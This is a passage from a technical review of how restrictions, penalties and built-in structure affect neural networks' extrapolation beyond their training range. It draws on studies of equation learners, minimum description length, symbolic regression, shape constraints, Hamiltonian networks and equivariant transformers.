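Using logarithms barely improved the network's predictions on the x² data. Outside the training range, a network that received log x and predicted log y had an error of 83.3 per cent, compared with 85.1 per cent for the network on raw x. Logarithms compress the inputs, but the test inputs still lay outside the training range, with log x running from 0 to 0.69 in training and from 0.69 to 2.30 in testing. The linear fit extrapolated correctly because it could represent only straight lines, whereas the network could also represent many other curves and training did not select the line.

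A simulated chemical reaction gave a similar result. The rate of change of each substance's concentration was the sum of a constant, a multiple of that concentration and a multiple of the product of two concentrations. A network trained on the raw concentrations had an error of 24.4 per cent outside the training range. Giving the network the three correct terms as inputs reduced the error to 16.9 per cent, and replacing it with linear regression on the same terms reduced the error to zero.

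Linear regression does not always predict better than a network outside the training range. For the target sin(x)cos(2x), Aguilar and colleagues supplied the sines and cosines of x and 2x as features. The target equals ½(sin 3x − sin x), and no weighted sum of these features produces sin 3x. Linear regression had an error of about 82 per cent outside the range, while a network, which can combine the features nonlinearly, had an error of 2.5 per cent. Because the features are periodic, inputs outside the range gave feature values similar to those seen in training, so the network's flexibility did no harm.

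The same distinction explains the results for two large pretrained models, TabPFN, which predicts missing values in tables, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series. The researchers left both models' weights unchanged. On the sine data, replacing x with its sine and cosine cut TabPFN's error outside the training range from 226.2 to 0.1 per cent. Logarithms did not reduce its error on the x² data, which was 85.4 per cent with them and 80.3 per cent without, because its predictions stayed within the range of the training values.

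TimesFM continued the sine curve with an error of only 8.9 per cent before it received any sine or cosine features. Its pretraining seems to have biased it towards waves. When it received data from the polynomial instead, its forecast still followed the sine, with an error of 9.5 per cent against the sine and 99.8 per cent against the polynomial.

Even a suitable model with the right features needs enough examples. Aguilar and colleagues tested this on targets with several periodic inputs, giving a network the exact sine and cosine of each. They scored predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. When the target was a product of four sines, the score outside the training range was −0.78 with 81 examples, 0.66 with 256 and 0.99 with 625. With eight inputs, 65,536 examples gave only 0.86. They estimate that the network needs roughly 4^d examples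 for d inputs.

In these tests, the scores inside and outside the training range were almost identical. The feature map had turned extrapolation into in-distribution generalisation, which still fails when data are scarce or noisy. In a related test with four inputs and 4,096 examples, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 raised the error of the network with correct features to 0.407, which is worse than the error of about 0.246 from predicting the average.

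In-range accuracy also did not reliably indicate whether the features were correct. With two periodic inputs, a map whose frequency was 10 per cent too low had an in-range error of 0.004, slightly lower than the exact map's 0.008. Outside the range, its error rose to 0.258, while the exact map's remained 0.008.

In another experiment, sequence models had to learn labels that repeated every P positions. Three types of model were given the position as a point on a circle with the correct period, and all had average errors of at most 0.2 per cent beyond the training length. Transformers that instead had to learn the frequency, by adjusting four of their own, made no errors within the training length when P = 64, but their average error beyond it was 66.7 per cent over three runs. The spread between runs is consistent with one complete success and two complete failures. Making the right solution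 available was therefore much less reliable than removing the alternatives, although the experiment didn't test a penalty that favoured the right frequency.

### A network whose units are mathematical operations

A decade earlier, Martius and Lampert (2016) built likely operations into a network in *Extrapolation and learning equations*. They designed this network, the equation learner, to be readable as a formula. Each layer forms weighted sums, as in an ordinary network, but its units perform different operations. Some leave a number unchanged, some take its sine or cosine, some apply a sigmoid, and others multiply two numbers. The final layer takes a weighted sum of the results.

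The original design includes sigmoid units, so ordinary sigmoid networks are special cases of it. It therefore added functions to the usual set and was not purely a restriction. The preference for short formulas came from the training, which used an L1 penalty. This penalty pushes many weights towards zero by adding λΣ|w| to the training error, where w stands for each weight and λ sets the penalty's strength.

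The penalty was off for the first quarter of training, because weights under the penalty tend to get stuck at zero instead of changing sign. It was then on until training was 95 per cent complete. In the last phase, Martius and Lampert switched it off but held every weight smaller than 0.001 in magnitude at zero. The remaining weights could then move to the values that best fitted the data, without being pulled towards zero. This phase turned a preference for small weights into a restriction, and the earlier training determined which connections were removed.

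To read the formula from a trained network, one starts at an output, follows the remaining connections back to the inputs, and writes down the operation at each unit. For a pendulum with angle x₁ and angular velocity x₂, the two targets were x₂/9.81 and −sin(x₁). One trained network gave 0.103x₂ and sin(−x₁). These match the targets except for a small error in the coefficient of x₂.

Different penalties and network sizes produced different formulas, so Martius and Lampert ranked the networks by their error on held-out data and by the number of units in use, and picked the one with the best combined rank. They reasoned that the simplest formula that fits well is most likely to be the right one.

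In the pendulum experiment, the training data covered angles and velocities between −2 and 2, with noise of 0.01. On inputs up to twice as far from zero, the equation learner's error was 0.016, compared with 0.364 for an ordinary network. The equation learner was also much more accurate at predicting the positions of simulated robot arms outside the training range.

In one experiment, the equation learner extrapolated well with the wrong formula. The target contained the product of x₂ and a cosine of x₁, and the learner's extrapolation error was 0.026, against 0.49 for the ordinary network. But its formula replaced the product with the sum of a sine and a cosine, which came close to the product for x₂ between −2 and 2, the range of the test. This formula needed five units and the true one needed at least six, so the rule favouring simplicity selected it. A person reading the formula would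 correctly understand what the network computes but be mistaken about the function that generated the data.

The network could represent another target, ⅓((1 + x₂)sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄). The true formula used fewer units than the approximations that training found, but nine out of ten runs missed it. The average error far outside the training range was 0.35, close to the ordinary network's 0.40. When Martius and Lampert removed the cosine units, every run found the right formula and the error fell to 0.011. This is good evidence that a hard limit can help by making the search easier, even when the network can already represent the right function and the selection rule would have ranked it higher. They could safely remove cosine because they knew the target didn't need it.

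The equation learner had no such advantage on a pendulum attached to a moving cart. The equations for this system involve division, which the equation learner could not perform. Its error just outside the training range was 0.062, more than three times the ordinary network's 0.018. Further out, the two were about equally inaccurate, with errors of 0.180 for the equation learner and 0.195 for the ordinary network.

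### What later equation learners changed

Adding division is difficult because a/b grows without limit as b approaches zero, which disrupts training. Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, put division only in the last layer and set its output to zero whenever the denominator fell below a threshold. They lowered the threshold gradually during training and penalised denominators that were too small. With division available, the network learned the cart-pendulum's motion from two random trial runs, and the researchers could use the learned equations to swing the pendulum upright.

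In the new version, the researchers also drew unlabelled inputs from the expected test range at regular intervals and penalised the network if its outputs there exceeded a chosen limit. The limit was 10 for outputs they expected to lie between −3 and 3. This penalty can rule out a formula that fits the training data but gives very large outputs elsewhere. To set it up, researchers have to know roughly which inputs will be tested and how large the correct outputs can be.

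Sahoo and colleagues found the earlier rule for choosing a formula unreliable in complicated cases. Using about 40 labelled points from outside the training range, they could identify the right network among more than a hundred candidates. The choice got worse when they also favoured networks with fewer units. They suggest that the number of units may be a misleading measure of simplicity, since a correct formula can use a trigonometric identity with more terms.

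Other versions changed how the operations are chosen or how the network is trained. *Neuro-Evolutionary Approach to Physics-Aware Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes the informed equation learner, in which an expert lists the components a formula may or may not contain. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) allows the weights to be complex numbers during training, which helps the optimiser get past points where division causes problems. *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data* (2026) trains a densely connected network, then removes connections in stages to produce a series of candidate formulas.

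None of these changes guarantees that the network can represent the right formula. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) notes that some laws, such as those with no concise symbolic form, have no exact representation in a network of this kind, whatever its size. Designers can then only approximate the law with larger and larger networks, which loses much of the readability that motivated the method.

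### Penalties that keep or lose a perfect solution

The equation learner's L1 penalty uses the size of the weights as a stand-in for simplicity. *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, 2025) gives an extreme example of how this can go wrong. One could write *War and Peace* in binary and store it in the digits after the decimal point of a single weight. The weight would be less than one, so the penalty would be tiny even though the network had memorised a whole novel.

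Minimum description length avoids this by adding the number of bits needed to describe the network to the number needed to describe the data with the network's help, and favouring the smallest total. Data that the network predicts well need fewer bits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) tests a version in which each weight is a fraction. The weight 0.02234 takes more bits to describe than the larger weight 0.1, because 1,117/50,000 contains larger integers than 1/10.

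The researchers tested the penalties on six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In one, each string is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Others contain correctly matched brackets, nested sums or simple English sentences about dogs. For each language, the researchers had a network that predicted the next symbol with exactly the right probabilities, or as near as they could measure. They started the search from this network, so any loss of accuracy would show that the search had moved away from a good solution.

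The search made random changes to the networks and kept those that scored better under a given penalty. Besides minimum description length and L1, the researchers tried L2, which penalises the squares of the weights. They also ran a search with no penalty but with a cap on the network's description length of about three times that of the starting network. The table shows how far each final network's prediction loss on test strings was above the theoretical optimum:

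| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | Size cap only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a and b | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal runs of a, b and c | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Simple English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

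(The negative figure is possible because the test set is finite.)

Minimum description length did best on every language, but it did not always keep the perfect solution. For the language with two kinds of bracket, the starting network took 579 bits to describe and the final one took 327. The final network's predictions were slightly worse, which added about nine bits to the description of the training data, but its total was still lower. With a finite data set, this penalty can also lead to a solution that is too simple.

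Minimum description length had a smaller advantage over L1 and L2 when the search could change only the network's weights, not its structure. On the three simplest languages, L1 and L2 then ended within 1.2 per cent of the optimum. On the simple English sentences, they ended 12.7 and 39.3 per cent above it, respectively, compared with 0.8 per cent for minimum description length.

Abudy and colleagues also used gradient descent, the usual method of small downhill steps, on three of the languages. Both L1 and L2 moved the networks away from their accurate starting points and did more harm than using no penalty. For one kind of bracket, the gap grew from 0.8 per cent to 5.0 per cent with L1, 4.4 per cent with L2 and 1.0 per cent without a penalty. However, the researchers used only one penalty strength, and a weaker one might have done less damage. They couldn't test minimum description length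 this way, because the length of a fraction jumps as a weight changes and gradient descent needs a smooth slope.

The perfect network was admissible in every search. The L1, L2 and description-length penalties were preferences that changed only how it ranked against other networks. The size cap was the only hard limit on complexity tested, and it did badly on most of the languages. It allowed the perfect network but also many larger ones that fitted the training data better by memorising accidental patterns in it. This supports Wilson's case for soft preferences, provided that the preference measures the right kind of simplicity.

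The results are weaker evidence about extrapolation. The tests weighted each string by its probability in the language, so they mostly measured accuracy on short, common strings like those in the training data. Abudy and colleagues suggest that smaller networks may also be easier to interpret, but they did not test this.

### Who supplied the right structure

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew what the solution needed and provided it. Aguilar and colleagues chose the period of the sine features and the terms of the chemical equation. Martius and Lampert chose operations that are common in mechanics and tested most of their networks on mechanical systems or on formulas made from those operations. Abudy and colleagues supplied the perfect networks as starting points, along with special units such as one that computes the remainder after division by three.

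The researchers decided how often the restriction was right in these experiments. The results therefore can't show how often a person studying an unfamiliar system would choose the right restriction, and counting the experiments in which restricted models did better wouldn't show this either.

One exception is S4D, a type of sequence model with a fixed-size memory. Aguilar and colleagues also trained it on the task with repeating labels, without giving it the positions or the period. With P = 512 and the smallest of three memory sizes, it made no errors beyond the training length. With the two larger memories, its average errors were 81.5 and 98.9 per cent. A general limit on memory may have worked as well as exact knowledge of the period. But Mamba, a related model, failed at all three sizes, so this is at most a hint that a restriction can work without detailed knowledge of the answer.

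A few labelled examples from outside the training range can replace some of that knowledge. In the sine trials, selecting a model using 25 noisy points from a strip only 5 per cent as wide as the training range identified the best one about as often as cross-validation did. Widening the strip to 20 per cent of the training range raised the success rate to 99 per cent. But this method only chooses among models already proposed, and it requires measurements from beyond the training range, which may be expensive, dangerous or impossible to obtain.

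## Tests on scientific and tabular data outside the training range

When nobody knows the true function, researchers can test extrapolation only with data they already have. They hold back one region of the data, train on the rest and measure the error on that region. The region might be all concrete more than 15 days old, the most recent months of sales or every compound that contains hydrogen. Such a test can't measure error beyond the range of the existing data, and researchers have to decide what counts as outside the training range.

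*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports over 700 tests on databases of computed material properties. Each test held out every material that contained a given element or had a given crystal symmetry. In one database, a graph network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 (1 is perfect) for 85 per cent of the held-out elements, and boosted decision trees did so for 68 per cent.

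Most of these tests measured interpolation. Li and colleagues mapped the materials using each model's representation of them and found that most test materials lay among the training materials. Earlier work had trained models on simpler compounds and treated their success on compounds of five or more elements as a sign that large models gain new abilities. But 92 per cent of those compounds fell in regions of the map that the training data already covered.

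A few tests were much harder. When the researchers held out materials containing oxygen, 87 per cent of the test materials in one database lay outside the training region, and on those ALIGNN did about as well as predicting their average value for each one. More training data sometimes increased the error. ALIGNN's error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold when the training set was enlarged from 10,000 to a million materials.

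The ranking of the models also changed. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the least accurate model on a random split of the main database, but it came first or second in the tests on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. ALIGNN was still the most accurate model in every test that held out a crystal symmetry. These results show that a random split can be a poor guide to which model will extrapolate best. They don't favour interpretable models, because the random forest is no easier to interpret than a neural network.

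How the inputs were described also seems to have mattered. A language model given text descriptions of the crystals did worst on most of the held-out elements. Li and colleagues suggest that it treated each element as an unrelated symbol. The other models received properties such as electronegativity, which can place an unfamiliar element between familiar ones, much as the sine and cosine features placed new angles among old ones.

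### Short formulas in held-out regions

In *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (2022), Muckley, Saal and colleagues compared readable models with black boxes on nine data sets covering quantities such as melting points, concrete strength and fish weight. For each data set, they used an algorithm to group similar rows into three to ten clusters, then assigned whole clusters at random to training, validation or testing. They repeated this ten times, and also made ten ordinary random splits to test interpolation.

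The black boxes were a random forest and a neural network with one layer of 100 neurons, both using all the original inputs. The readable model was a straight line fitted to a single constructed feature. To find the feature, a program raised inputs to various powers or took their logarithms, then multiplied between two and five of the results together. It did this 500,000 times for each split and kept the product that correlated best with the target in the validation set. One feature for concrete strength was

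(cement^½ × age^¼) / (fine aggregate^½ × water^(3/2)).

Anyone can see from this formula that the model predicts stronger concrete when there is more cement and less water.

Muckley and colleagues divided each model's typical error by the spread of the true values in the test set. On random splits, the median ratio was 0.67 for the linear models and 0.33 for the black-box models, which had the lower error in 87 per cent of comparisons. On held-out clusters, the linear models' median was 0.81, about 5 per cent higher than the black-box models' 0.77, and the black-box models had the lower error in 60 per cent of comparisons.

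The gap narrowed mainly because the black boxes' error more than doubled, while the lines' error rose by about a fifth. Predicting the test region's average for every row would score 1, so neither kind of model extrapolated well on a typical split. The black boxes still had the lower median error and won most of the comparisons. The study therefore supports the claim that a very strict restriction, which doubled the error in interpolation, can add little error outside the training region, but it doesn't show that restricting a model improves extrapolation.

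Two design choices may have favoured the linear models. First, in the extrapolation tests, the program chose the linear models' feature using labelled data from validation clusters outside the training region, and the black boxes did not train on those data. In the earlier sine trials, even a few labelled points from outside the training range greatly improved the choice of model. Second, Muckley and colleagues left the black boxes on their default settings, arguing that tuning often improves interpolation but worsens extrapolation. That may be true, but a tuned network might still have done better.

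The results behind these averages differed greatly between data sets. For fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules, the lines almost always predicted the held-out clusters more accurately than the black boxes did, and the constructed features for both correlated very strongly with the target. Muckley and colleagues suggest using that correlation as a rough guide to when a line will extrapolate better. Adding the constructed feature to the black boxes' original inputs improved their extrapolation or left it unchanged in most cases, so someone who cares only about accuracy can use the feature without restricting the model to a line.

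*Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) cites evidence that simple linear or seasonal models have outperformed large pretrained networks at long-range forecasting.

### Replacing a trained network with a formula

Searching directly for formulas becomes impractical when a problem has many inputs. The equation learner avoids this by training a network that can itself be read as a formula. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues instead trained a graph network and then replaced its parts with formulas (*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, 2020).

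One test of the method used a simulation of dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the simulation contained 215,854 of them. The task was to predict each halo's overdensity from the masses, positions and velocities of the halo and its neighbours. Overdensity measures how far the density of matter at the halo exceeds the average.

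In the graph network, one small network turned each pair of neighbouring halos into a list of numbers called a message, and another turned the sum of each halo's messages into a prediction. An L1 penalty on the messages left useful information in only one number per message. Eureqa, a program that repeatedly varies formulas and keeps the simpler and more accurate ones, then found a formula for each small network separately.

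Splitting the problem in this way makes the search far easier. If each part has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once means considering 10^18 combinations, while searching separately means considering two billion formulas. Cranmer and colleagues put the two formulas together and refitted the constants to the data. For a halo of mass M, the result was

overdensity = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M),

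where e is a sum over the neighbours. A neighbour of mass m at distance r contributes (C₄ + m) / (C₅ + (C₆r)^C₇), and the Cs are fitted constants. On the full data, the formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand. The researchers could explain why heavier and closer neighbours count for more, but they described the other differences from the hand-designed formula as less clear. So even a formula short enough to write on one line was only partly understood.

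To test extrapolation, they removed the 20 per cent of halos with an overdensity above 1 and repeated the whole procedure. They obtained a formula of the same form, with these average errors:

| Model | Training halos | Held-out halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network's error more than doubled outside the training range, while the formula's rose by only 10 per cent. The formula came from the network but could not express everything the network had learned. The part it left out seems to have reduced error on the training halos and increased it elsewhere.

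The result is striking, but it comes from one held-out region of one simulation. The first column gives errors on the training data, so part of the network's advantage there may be memorisation. The researchers chose the held-out halos by their output values, so the test shows that the formula could predict larger values than any in training, but not that it would work for unfamiliar masses or distances.

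Cranmer and colleagues also compared a hard limit with a preference, using simulated particles with known forces. The hard limit restricted each message to two or three numbers, to match the dimensions of space. The preference allowed 100 numbers but applied the L1 penalty. With limited training time, the penalised networks usually predicted new simulations better than the hard-limited ones.

The hard limit more reliably produced interpretable messages. The researchers measured how well a combination of the true force components accounted for the messages, with 1 being a perfect match. In the eight reported simulations, networks with the hard limit scored at least 0.947. Penalised networks scored at least 0.977 in six simulations but almost zero in the two with electric charges, and networks with neither scored almost zero in all eight. This fits the earlier argument that soft preferences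 improve interpretability less than hard limits do.

Arzani, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and generalizing deep learning in physics-based problems with functional linear models*, provide more comparisons between networks and formulas. The inputs were grids of 28 by 28 numbers, such as the stiffness of a material at each point. Their restricted model was a weighted sum of terms from a fixed list. A typical term multiplies the input by a simple function, such as a bell curve, and adds up the result over the whole grid. The table gives average errors, which can be compared only within a row:

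| Task | Network, training | Formula, training | Network, outside | Formula, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain energy, first image set | 4.57 | 7.29 | 23.98 | 8.93 |
| Strain energy, second image set | 9.55 | 8.92 | 141.69 | 90.57 |
| Maximum flow speed in a porous material | 0.0038 | 0.011 | 0.17 | 0.054 |
| Flow speed at each point in a porous material | 0.0019 | 0.0055 | 0.014 | 0.0073 |
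| Flow speed at each point in a narrowed vessel | 0.00058 | 0.0042 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Friction on the wall of the same vessel | 0.0018 | 0.0013 | 0.18 | 0.042 |

The formula had the lower error outside the training range in five of the six tests. The tests in the last two rows used the same simulations and the same shift, from slower flows in training to faster flows in testing. The formula's error was less than a quarter of the network's for wall friction, but about 1.7 times the network's for flow speed. So knowing the data and the type of shift was not enough to predict which model would extrapolate better.

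The score of five out of six is probably too favourable, because Arzani and colleagues used test results to choose a method. For the maximum flow speed, their usual method, which removes most of the terms, did poorly on the held-out data, so they switched to an L2 penalty. That penalty shrinks weights without removing any of the 128 terms listed for the task. They call their models interpretable because the models are sums with relatively few terms, and they leave the physical interpretation to future work.

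### Guaranteeing the direction of an effect

Researchers who cannot write down a formula may still know that an effect should go in one direction. They may also know that it should have diminishing returns, so that each further increase in the input adds less than the one before. *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization* (Gupta, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flat hunter, who should value a move from 50 to 60 square metres more than one from 90 to 100.

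The simplest model is additive, with a separate curve for each input. Each curve consists of adjustable heights at fixed points, joined by straight lines. The curve never falls if each height is at least as large as the one before, and it has diminishing returns if no segment is steeper than the one before. Heights of 0, 5, 8 and 9 at evenly spaced points meet both conditions. Raising the last height to 12 would break the second, because the curve would rise by 3 and then by 4. After each small batch of training examples, the program replaces the heights with the nearest set that meets every condition.

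Gupta and colleagues use lattices for effects that depend on several inputs together. A lattice is a table of outputs for combinations of input values, and the model interpolates between the entries. Similar inequalities between neighbouring entries keep the output from falling when a constrained input rises.

This guarantees that, whatever the other inputs are, increasing the constrained input will never lower the prediction, and each further increase will add no more than the last. The reader can know this without inspecting a plot or trusting an explanation. However, the guarantee doesn't cover the size of the effect or the unconstrained inputs, and it doesn't show that the expert's belief is true.

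The guarantee is also limited outside the specified input range. The model treats any input above the maximum as the maximum, so its output becomes flat and misses any trend that continues. The output is also flat below the minimum and can start rising once the input enters the range, which violates diminishing returns.

Gupta and colleagues tested these constraints on five real data sets. The best test of extrapolation used sales of wooden jigsaw puzzles, because they split the data by time. They expected sales to rise with the number of reviews, but by less for each additional review. Adding constraints reduced the error from 8,838 to 8,315 for the lattices and from 8,270 to 8,189 for the additive model. For a network with curvature constraints, the error fell from 7,931 to 6,927 when they also required its output to rise with the number of reviews.

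They concluded that the constraints were most valuable on this data set. Yet an ordinary unconstrained deep network had an error of 5,652, lower than that of any constrained model. This is only weak evidence against the constraints, because it comes from one split with 156 training examples, but it does not show that they improved on the best unconstrained model.

On the other data sets, the constraints mostly had little effect on accuracy and sometimes reduced it. One task was to predict how well search results matched a query, using almost 1.3 million training examples. Requiring effects to go in the expected direction reduced the additive model's error from 0.743 to 0.701 but increased the lattices' error from 0.639 to 0.654. Gupta and colleagues think the lattices lost accuracy because they had to satisfy the constraints even where data were scarce, which left less flexibility to fit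 the regions with plenty of data. The researchers considered this loss acceptable in return for sensible behaviour everywhere.

Comparing single training runs of constrained and unconstrained networks can be misleading, because the results depend partly on chance. On a task about pricing internet domain names, the unconstrained network had a test error of 2.00 and a constrained one 0.0022. When the researchers retrained each network 100 times with the same settings, only six of the unconstrained runs were as bad as the first, and only five of the constrained runs were as good. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) reports a similar problem in an extrapolation test, where errors ranged from about 29 to 185 across 1,000 random starts of one network.

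Constraints may reduce the variation in test error between retrainings. With a tenth of the search data, the standard deviation of the test error across five retrainings was 1.69 for the unconstrained network and below 0.09 for both constrained networks. A user who can train only one model may care more about this consistency than about a small difference in average error.

### Constraining the average effect of an input

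An expert may know the shape of an effect, and not only its direction, without knowing the complete formula. For example, an expert may know that the strength of concrete should grow roughly with the logarithm of its age, but not how the ingredients contribute. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) presents a way to use this kind of knowledge.

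Partial dependence is a model's average output as one input changes. To calculate it for concrete at 28 days, one takes every sample in the data, sets its age to 28 days, leaves its ingredients alone and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other ages gives a curve. The expert supplies its expected shape, here a × ln(age) + b, and training minimises

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × gap between the two curves,

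where the gap is an average of squared differences and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The constants a and b can also be learned. At regular intervals, the program pauses the network's training and adjusts them to fit the network's current curve. Although Claes and colleagues call this a constraint, it is only a preference.

The penalty can be calculated without measured strengths, so researchers can apply it at ages for which they have no data. Claes and colleagues compared applying it at the ages in the training data with applying it at evenly spaced ages across the whole range. They trained networks on 100, 50 or 25 samples of concrete no more than 15 days old, and tested them on 706 older samples.

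At every training size, applying the penalty at evenly spaced ages gave a far lower error than using no penalty, and the error was close to that of networks trained on samples of all ages. Applying the penalty only at the training ages helped little, and with fewer samples it did more harm than good. The results were similar for the acidity of lakes and rivers, where the researchers trained on water with low alkalinity and tested on the rest. In that test, applying the penalty only at the training values gave the worst networks, which supports Sartor and colleagues' warning about penalties applied only at the training examples. To get better results, the researchers had to know roughly which inputs the network would later be given.

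To test what happens when the expert is wrong, Claes and colleagues also replaced the logarithm of age with the square root of age, which likewise rises ever more slowly. Within the training range, this penalty was no better than having no penalty, but for older concrete it worked almost as well as the logarithm.

That tolerance may not extend very far. Suppose a logarithmic curve and a square-root curve both rise by 10 units between day 1 and day 15. By day 28, the logarithm has risen by about 12 units and the square root by 15, but by day 365 they have risen by 22 and 63. The result may therefore depend on how many of the test samples were very old. The researchers did not try a badly wrong shape, such as an exponential, which gave enormous errors when Aguilar and colleagues fitted it to a power law.

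Putting the right formula inside a model can be less effective than penalising departures from it. Claes and colleagues also tested APHYNITY, an earlier method that adds the expert's formula to the output of an ordinary network and discourages unnecessary contributions from the network. On older concrete, APHYNITY did about as badly as a network with no expert knowledge. The ordinary network can cancel or distort the formula's logarithm, so adding the formula removes no functions from the admissible set.

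The partial-dependence curve is less informative than a shape constraint because it is an average, and Claes and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can cancel opposite effects. If a model predicts that half of all mixtures get stronger with age and the other half get weaker by the same amount, the curve is flat, although age affects every prediction. A curve of the expected shape therefore does not show how the predicted strength of any particular mixture changes with age. Gupta and colleagues' constraints, by contrast, apply to every prediction within the input range.

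The method also takes longer to train. Each point on the curve requires a prediction for every sample, so 100 samples and 256 points require 25,600 predictions to calculate the curve once. A million samples would require 256 million. Averaging over a random subset of the samples reduces the number of predictions but makes the curve less precise. Claes and colleagues do not expect this to be a serious limitation, because they intend the method mainly for problems with little data.

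## Experiments that switch one constraint on or off

In most of the comparisons on scientific data, the restricted model differed in several ways from the model it was compared with. Muckley and colleagues' linear models, for example, had fewer adjustable constants than the neural network and used a specially constructed feature, and either difference could have affected their accuracy. A more informative experiment adds or removes a single constraint in one network and keeps everything else as similar as possible.

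### Which constraint makes Hamiltonian networks accurate

Hamiltonian neural networks, which predict how mechanical systems move, combine several constraints. Physicists can describe such a system by its positions q, its momenta p (mass times velocity, in simple cases) and a function H(q, p) called the Hamiltonian, which usually equals the total energy. The motion follows from the slopes of H:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

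For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, H is p²/2m + kq²/2. The position q changes at the rate p/m, which is the velocity, and the momentum p changes at the rate −kq, which is the force of the spring. A Hamiltonian network outputs only an estimate of H, and a program calculates the motion from the slopes of that estimate. The usual alternative is a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation), which outputs the rates of change directly.

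Hamiltonian networks often predict much more accurately than neural ODEs, and researchers commonly credited energy conservation. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, separated four assumptions that these networks make:

- The network models rates of change instead of future states.
- Positions change only through velocity, and forces act only on momentum. This is called second-order structure.
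- The network's own estimate of the energy stays constant as the system moves.
- The motion is symplectic, which means that it preserves areas in the space of positions and momenta. A cluster of nearby starting states can stretch, but it cannot shrink towards a point.

Neural ODEs share the first assumption, so it can't explain the difference. To test the others, Gruver and colleagues simulated frictionless pendulums, some with rigid links and some with springs. They scored each network's predictions over periods 20 times as long as those in training.

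A Hamiltonian network keeps its estimate of the energy, H, constant, but the estimate can be wrong. Training compares only the motions, which depend on the slopes of H, and small errors in slope can add up to a large error in H. In the tests, the error in the true energy grew steadily over time for both Hamiltonian networks and neural ODEs. When the two had the same prediction error, they also violated energy conservation by about the same amount. This evidence is indirect, because any sufficiently accurate prediction nearly conserves energy, whatever made it accurate.

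Gruver and colleagues tested symplectic structure more directly, by training neural ODEs with a penalty on departures from it. The improvement was negligible even at the best penalty strength, and networks with very small departures did not consistently predict better. A motion of this kind is symplectic exactly when some Hamiltonian produces it, so a network that fully satisfied the penalty would also conserve its own energy function. The result therefore counts against both symplectic structure and energy conservation as explanations, although a penalty only discourages departures and a hard constraint might act differently.

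Second-order structure made a large difference to accuracy. To add it to a neural ODE, the researchers set the rate of change of position equal to the velocity, so the network had to learn only the acceleration. Its accuracy came close to that of the Hamiltonian networks. They also removed the structure from a Hamiltonian network by letting it learn H as a single function instead of as kinetic energy plus potential energy. The network still conserved its estimated energy and produced symplectic motion, but its predictions were much worse.

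Hamiltonian networks, which learn the energy, kept an advantage on pendulums described by their joint angles, where the formula for the energy is much shorter than the formula for the acceleration. The advantage disappeared on spring pendulums described by x and y coordinates, where the two formulas are about equally complex. As in Xu and colleagues' gravity task, the gain seems to have come from giving the network something simpler to learn.

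The extra constraints hurt performance when they were wrong. Hamiltonian networks without extra terms conserve energy, so they were a poor fit for damped pendulums, which lose energy to friction. A neural ODE with second-order structure nearly matched a Hamiltonian network with extra terms for friction, and used far fewer parameters. On simulated walking and hopping robots, Hamiltonian networks struggled to fit even the training data and did worse than plain neural ODEs on every system tested. Second-order neural ODEs did best. But on two further systems, a rotor and a pendulum with magnets, plain neural ODEs beat both alternatives, perhaps because the more complicated networks were harder to train.

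The assumption that mattered most in this study was a hard limit, because it rules out any motion in which position changes at a rate other than the velocity. It was safe to impose because it is true by definition, whereas energy conservation holds only for some systems. Wilson, a co-author of the study, nevertheless later argued that designers should prefer soft biases to hard limits. The study also gives a reason for caution in reading the learned H as the system's energy, since the function may have roughly the right slopes but the wrong values.

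### Building in symmetry or learning it from data

A network can also learn a symmetry from examples. Designers often encourage this with data augmentation, which adds randomly rotated or shifted copies of the training examples. If augmentation leads to the same accuracy as a built-in symmetry, the only advantage of building it in is the guarantee that the network obeys the symmetry.

A network f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every input x and every permitted transformation g. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested the value of equivariance on simulations of three to ten solid objects falling and colliding. A network was given the objects' positions at two moments and had to predict their positions at a third. Rotating the scene and the direction of gravity together leaves the physics unchanged.

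The researchers compared an ordinary transformer with one that was equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. They first fixed the amount of computation and varied the training data from two million to 200 billion distinct tokens, each representing one triangle on an object's surface. With little data, the equivariant transformer had a much lower error. Data augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary transformer made thousands of passes through the data.

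When every training example was new, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer still did better. Its error was about half the ordinary transformer's at every training budget from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. Both errors fell at similar rates as the budget grew. The fitted curves would meet at around 10^27 operations if extended, but the rates are too uncertain for this to be a useful prediction.

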